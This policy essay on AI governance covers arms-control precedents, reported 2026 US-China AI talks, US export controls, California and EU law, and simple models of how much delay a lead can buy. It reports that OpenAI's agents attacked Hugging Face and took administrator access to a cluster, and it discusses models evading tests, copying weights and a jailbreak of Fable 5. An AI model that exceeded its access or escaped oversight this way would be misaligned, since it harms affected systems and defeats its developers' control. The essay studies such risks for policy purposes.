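The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

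The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. It ran much of its weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical company. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued for years about whether to believe them. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

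Even when a state keeps to a limit, a rival that cannot check may not believe it. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but this did not reassure the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had assumed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their former sites in 1991.

Large AI projects should be easier to find than biological weapons programmes. A vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory, whereas a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a building that satellites can see. But a ban on AI research would share many of the Biological Weapons Convention's weaknesses, since the same experiment can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. Automation could make violations harder to detect, because a project in which AI did most of the work would have few people who might defect and reveal it.

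### Nuclear safeguards

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their nuclear material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month, because a state might need only weeks to turn it into weapon parts. Its aim for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work, is a year.

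An AI agreement could likewise base its inspection schedule on how quickly a state could use what it had hidden. Under MIRI's draft treaty, states would update their chip registers every 90 days. A violator could finish most of a 100-day training run between updates, so the draft depends heavily on continuous checks, such as cameras and power meters.

Iraq let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into its declared nuclear sites while it worked secretly on a bomb, partly in other buildings at a complex they were inspecting. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which countries can agree to give the agency more information and wider access.

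In 1992, inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection and announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal then froze its reactors for some years, but it left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Other governments did not stop it, although they had fourteen years' warning.

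Safeguards are harder for AI than for nuclear weapons for two reasons. First, a bomb needs roughly as much plutonium now as it did decades ago, but the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall tenfold in a year, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller amounts of compute. Second, the states under full nuclear safeguards are mostly weaker than those that enforce the rules, while an AI agreement would mainly have to restrain the United States and China, and no third country is strong enough to punish either.

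### What could the others do to a violator?

The simplest response to a violation is for the other side to resume development. In the assurance game the threat to do so is believable, because racing is the best reply to a rival who races. But the violator keeps any head start it has gained, so the loss may be closer to the 2 in the table than to the 30. Resuming the race also brings back the danger that led both sides to sign.

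Heavier penalties are less believable because they also hurt the state that imposes them. Cutting trade hurts exporters in both countries, and sabotage could start a war. A government might use such penalties against a large secret training run but would be unlikely to use them against a state that declared its chips late. An agreement therefore needs smaller penalties for smaller breaches.

One Cold War case shows that patient pressure can work. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited it. The United States eventually made further agreements on strategic weapons conditional on its removal, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The Soviet government wanted the next treaty more than the radar, which is a good reason to structure an AI agreement so that each side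 keeps getting something from it, such as new chips or access to shared safety research. But the pressure took six years to work, and while the radar never became fully operational in that time, a hidden AI project might be finished much sooner.

Decisions by committee could waste much of that time. Like the Soviet veto in the Security Council, the consensus rule in MIRI's draft would let an accused superpower block collective inspections. An agreement could avoid this by making some consequences automatic. For example, if a state refused an inspection, suppliers could stop shipping it new chips, without another vote, until it allowed the inspection. This would work best while China depends on foreign chips. China would need something comparable to withhold if the United States broke the agreement. It may already have this in its exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need.

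### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials began with much less than this. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the summit in Washington that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Trump did not expect the summit to produce any guardrails. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China did too.

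At the summit, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House reported that they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI.

Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has publicly defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it is unclear what either side would have to report. By mid-November, the governments had also not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

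Another limit is that a government can warn its rival only about what its companies have noticed and reported to it. OpenAI, for example, traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight. These are the right subjects for reducing the risk of losing control, if the assessments also cover models that companies use only internally.

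Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports.

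The most specific result was a pledge that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement, which Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The pledge also limits only what armies may hand over to AI, so it would not restrain a system that acts without permission.

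By early December, neither government appeared to have published results from a separate November session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Is this the beginning of an agreement?

Sceptics can point out that nothing agreed so far slows any developer. Erica Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel have no verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

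American officials have also said openly that their cooperation has limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports. Bessent, who praised the military pledge, said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

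The wider US-China relationship is fragile too. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). George Chen, a consultant quoted in that article, thinks the two sides may start with farm trade because AI and chip controls are much more contentious. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who think Trump has gained little from this year's three summits. If that view spreads in Washington, it will be harder to win support for concessions on AI.

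The hopeful view is that any contact between Washington and Beijing is progress, because there was so little before. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

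An incident channel could also lead both governments to raise their estimates of the danger, if American and Chinese officials told each other about agents that had escaped a test. In the example above, these higher estimates turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But the reports would have to be candid, and each side might suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down.

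The Cold War gives some reason to hope that rival states will agree to limits and inspections, but not that they will do so quickly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, and their inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites only in 1988. If AI capabilities keep growing at their present rate, even the nine years between the hotline and the treaty would be far too long.

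### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring in more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the principle that people always keep control of AI. He said self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

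*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter from the leaders of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. They warned that nobody knows how to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend", and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. This kind of assessment could persuade a government that mutual restraint is worth more than winning, although Britain is not one of the two main competitors.

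Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims. None of these would by itself limit how fast a company could improve its models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This avoids burdening British companies alone, but Britain would be asking other states to accept duties that it has not yet written into its own law.

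Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on such guardrails but needs the United States and China to support them. The United States has asked the G20 not to create bodies to oversee AI, while China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

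Incident reporting is probably the easiest part of the compact to agree on, because the United States and China have already accepted the idea in an agreement with each other. That agreement still lacks a definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one. Britain could propose both without asking either country to accept a new regulator.

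## How much can be done without international verification?

Some precautions against losing control of AI help whoever takes them. A company can practise shutting down its own agents immediately, whereas two governments may take years to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Other precautions work only if someone checks that companies carry them out, which a government can do on its own territory. A few achieve little unless rivals take them too.

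| Measure | What it depends on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | The developer alone | Better understanding of a model prevents faults whatever rivals do |
| Protecting model weights | The developer, with government help against foreign spies | It preserves both the lead and control over copies |
| Prepared shutdown | The developer alone | Staff can end an incident sooner |
| Testing | Domestic checks | A company in a hurry has a reason to test too little |
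| Incident reporting | Domestic checks | The company that reports is embarrassed, while others get most of the benefit |
| A short waiting period | Domestic checks and a lead | It costs time, but less than the lead |
| A long pause or a fixed limit on capabilities | Rivals doing the same | A rival that ignores it overtakes |

Resilience also works without cooperation from rivals. IFP recommends choosing measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. Most of the measures in the upper rows meet that standard.

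### What developers gain from doing alone

Safety research makes faults rarer and easier to notice. OpenAI found that its production set-up could cut its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which is good evidence that existing methods help. But the finding comes from models whose misbehaviour people can still recognise, so it may not apply to much more capable ones.

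AI may speed up this research too. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days proposing and testing ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent. Two people are a very small sample. Models also do best on problems where a score shows whether an idea worked, and many safety problems have no such score.

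Protecting model weights reduces the risk by stopping thieves from running a model without its developer's monitoring and by stopping a model from copying itself to a computer where its developer cannot shut it down. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The same is true once someone steals them.

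A model's weights are large files, so a developer can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. Under the limit Scher and Thiergart suggested for a group of 128 chips, copying out Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days, which gives guards time to notice. But a thief who controlled 1,000 such groups could send a thousandth of the file from each and finish in under two hours, so the developer would also have to limit the combined traffic from all the groups.

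Companies do not yet seem able to keep out the strongest attackers. In July, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and a foreign intelligence service would have more resources and patience. IFP wants the Department of War, intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility. This would be worth doing even if loss of control were unlikely, because the theft of model weights would also help rivals catch up with the United States.

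A shutdown procedure specifies in advance who may stop a model and how. Staff must be able to end its running jobs, revoke its credentials, cut its network connections and lock its weights, using controls that its agents cannot access. They also need an older model to fall back on, or they will hesitate to switch off a model that customers and colleagues depend on.

Two events in 2026 tested parts of such a procedure. On 12 June, Anthropic cut off every user of its two newest models on the day a government order took effect. In July, OpenAI stopped its test runs after tracing the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it.

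Neither case involved a system that resisted being switched off. In July, most of the delay came from failing to notice the attack, so a faster off switch would have helped much less than better monitoring. A company can also shut down only the copies it controls, so shutdown depends on protecting the weights.

### What needs a domestic check

Testing a model before wide release can reveal dangerous abilities or tendencies while few people have access to it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to airliners, which regulators test and can ground. He would require outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Either a government agency or private organisations that it authorised and inspected could run the tests.

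Testing can find weaknesses in a model's safeguards that the developer can then fix, but it cannot show that none remain. In the month before Anthropic launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of staff working on the model's safeguards. Amazon researchers still found a way round them, and the government acted on their report three days after the launch. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

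Tests for loss of control are harder, since a model may behave well because it detects the test, but they can still justify precautions. METR's early warning about rogue deployments could have prompted such precautions, but nobody had a duty to act on it before the July attack.

Incident reports let other developers look for the same fault and help officials recognise a pattern. After the incidents of summer 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, said voluntary reports from AI companies were not enough. Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use models internally.

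The July attack supports this view. If OpenAI had been required to report the forbidden activity that one of its teams saw in late May, an outside specialist might have recognised the danger in time. However, this requirement would not have helped in the four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, because OpenAI did not yet know its own agents were responsible.

### What the US government did in June 2026

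The United States has no general law on frontier models, but it intervened in two releases within a month. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It has three main parts on frontier models:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", based on classified tests of their hacking ability.
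2. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners.
3. Developers and the government choose together which partners get early access.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not have used the order to impose licensing anyway, because it relies on no existing law that would permit it.

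Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both products for everyone.

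The government was responding to Amazon's report that Fable 5 had found several software flaws and written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code. If so, the order removed very little danger. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic promised it earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

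The episode also showed that officials and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale that would score how much a bypass adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. This scale is for misuse, and one for loss of control would need different criteria, such as whether the agents hid their actions and whether staff could stop them.

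The next model to be restricted was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company released on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had not expected to be limited to about 20 partners or to need government approval for each customer. It objected to making this the "long-term default". By 8 July, the administration had cleared a broad launch.

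FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme was in practice compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion, because no developer could easily refuse a request after what happened to Anthropic. The government reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

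Secrecy makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who lets his own party, but not its opponents, use a new model before an election. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to make that power temporary and subject to disclosure and court review.

These events show that the US government can stop an American company from selling a model within a day, without a treaty, but not that it can prevent a loss of control. The July attack began the day after the reported clearance of GPT-5.6, and some of the agents involved ran on that model. The government had worried about what customers or foreign spies might do with GPT-5.6, but the attack came from tests inside the company.

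### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of what happens inside companies. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that also covers the risks of using models internally, and regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it partly because companies that broke their published commitments would face fines.

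But SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which the July attack did not. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the July agents met that condition.

California's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is a second weakness. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than that, according to figures Faisal reported. If those figures include all later training, some of the world's most capable models fall below the threshold.

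The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, ordering a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

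These duties apply to American and Chinese companies if they offer such a model in Europe. A company that uses a model only for its own research outside Europe can largely avoid them.

| Rule | What officials can do | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Test models that developers volunteer | Covered only if the developer chooses |
| US export controls | Bar foreigners from using a model | American staff can go on using them |
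| California's SB 53 | Require safety plans and reports of some incidents, and seek fines | Covered by risk assessments, but the state cannot stop their use |
| EU AI Act | Require tests and security, impose fines, order a withdrawal | Largely outside the rules until the company offers them in Europe |

None of these rules lets officials stop a company from using a dangerous new model in its own research. This is the largest gap in domestic law on loss of control, because automated AI research takes place before any release and may never lead to one. A government could close this gap without foreign cooperation by requiring the same tests before internal use, with embedded evaluators to check that the company ran them.

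Open-weight models are another gap in domestic regulation. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate them.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to check frontier models for catastrophic risks and to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July.

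One complaint about Anthropic's draft is that evaluators, though registered with the government, could certify themselves and be paid by the companies they checked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft was also weaker than the proposal in Amodei's own June essay, under which the government would authorise and inspect private evaluators.

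Critics also objected to how hard it would be to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to prove to a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The court would not defer to the department or to the evaluators. The draft required the court to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it in use.

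The July attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage. To block the research model under this draft, officials would have had to persuade a judge that it was about to do something much worse. Gathering that evidence could take weeks, longer than the agents needed to carry out the July attack.

The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Anthropic's version would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026) had already made a similar complaint in July, in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state law.

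Parts of Anthropic's draft are defensible. Hashim thinks it handles company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. The requirement to go to court also makes sense for a company that had just lost two products to an unexplained use of export controls. A better compromise would let officials stop a model immediately for a short period, then require them to justify the order in court. That would allow a quick response to runaway agents without giving the president a permanent veto.

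Anthropic has promised to rewrite its draft bill's wording on state laws, which its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called "not precise enough". Cimino also said that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company's draft becomes the starting point for negotiations, so a weak draft makes an even weaker law more likely.

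The law that Amodei outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would go considerably further by letting the government stop training and internal use. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

### How much delay a lead can buy

If Congress passed a speed limit for American developers and China did not, how much delay the United States could accept would depend on its lead.

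Suppose two developers improve at the same steady speed, with the leader L months ahead. The leader then slows to a fraction s of its former speed. The follower gains 1 − s months on it every month, and catches up after:

T = L / (1 − s)

In that time, the leader makes only sT months' worth of progress instead of T. It has therefore delayed its own progress by:

T − sT = (1 − s)T = L

The leader can delay its progress by at most the length of its lead without falling behind, however sharply it slows down. If it is seven months ahead, the most it can delay is seven months.

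The choice of speed still affects when the delay comes. Suppose a dangerous capability is 3.5 months away at normal speed, and the leader returns to normal speed as soon as the follower catches up:

| Leader's speed | Follower catches up after | Total delay by then | Delay before the dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
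| 75% | 28 months | 7 months | 1.2 months |
| 90% | 70 months | 7 months | 0.4 months |

If the danger is close, the leading company should slow down sharply, because a gentle slowdown uses up the lead gradually and most of the delay would come after the danger has arrived. If the danger is several years away, a gentle slowdown eventually produces the same total delay and disrupts the company less.

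The relevant lead also depends on who slows down. A single company that is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor can delay by only one month before losing its lead. If a law slows all American companies together, they can delay by about seven months, which is the whole national lead. This is the best argument for a domestic speed limit that needs no foreign verification.

The calculation assumes that the follower's speed stays the same. If Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models, they will slow down when American companies do. If American companies halve their speed and Chinese developers slow to 80 percent of their current speed as a result, the gap closes by only 0.3 months each month. It then lasts 23 months instead of 14, and the American delay grows to nearly 12 months. If the follower instead speeds up by a quarter, perhaps by automating its own research,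 the delay shrinks to less than five months.

Theft of the leader's model weights could shrink its lead without giving it any delay in return. A follower that stole the leader's newest model would match it at once, though it might still be slower to build the next one. If the theft halved the effective lead, the delay available to the leader would fall from 7 months to 3.5. Sharing safety methods would not shorten the lead unless the methods also improved capabilities, and it would reduce the danger if the follower caught up.

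### Reducing the risk at some developers but not others

A lead is no help if a careless developer loses control of its own system. Suppose four developers each have a 5 percent chance of a lasting loss of control over some period, and that a failure at any one of them would be a disaster for everyone. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5 percent

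Now suppose two of the developers halve their risk to 2.5 percent and the other two change nothing:

1 − 0.95² × 0.975² ≈ 14.2 percent

This reduces the overall risk by about a quarter, without any agreement or inspection. If one developer stopped completely, the reduction would be almost the same, since three developers with a 5 percent risk each have a combined risk of 14.3 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why careful developers can reduce the danger considerably even if others ignore them, but cannot remove most of it.

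| Case | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Four developers at 5% | 18.5% |
| Two of them halve their risk | 14.2% |
| All four halve their risk | 9.6% |
| Two halve their risk, and the other two rush and reach 7.4% | 18.5% |
| Two halve their risk, but a thief steals a model and runs it with a 20% risk | 31.4% |

Sharing safety methods could therefore more than double the benefit. If the two careful developers published what they had learned and the others adopted it, the overall risk would fall to 9.6 percent instead of 14.2. A developer has less reason to keep a better monitoring method secret than a better training method, because a disaster at a competitor would harm the developer too. The method must also take little time and effort to use, or a company in a hurry will ignore it.

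The row with the two rushing developers shows how slowing down unilaterally could backfire. If caution at two companies encouraged the others to take more risks, raising the risk at each from 5 to 7.4 percent would cancel the benefit. Safety research and better security are less likely than a long pause to provoke this, because a company can do both without losing ground to rivals.

Theft raises the risk most in this example because it adds a fifth operator, which may lack the original developer's monitoring and experience. If that operator has a 20 percent chance of losing control, the overall risk rises well above its starting level, despite the improvements at two companies. A developer that spends heavily on making its model safe but guards the weights poorly could therefore increase the overall risk.

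However, these risks may not be independent, because frontier companies use similar methods and the same hidden fault could affect all of them. In the extreme case, where all four would fail in the same circumstances, the overall risk would be 5 percent instead of 18.5 percent. Halving the risk at two developers would then not lower the overall risk, since the other two would still fail just as often. Only a remedy that all four adopted would lower it, which makes sharing safety methods even more important.
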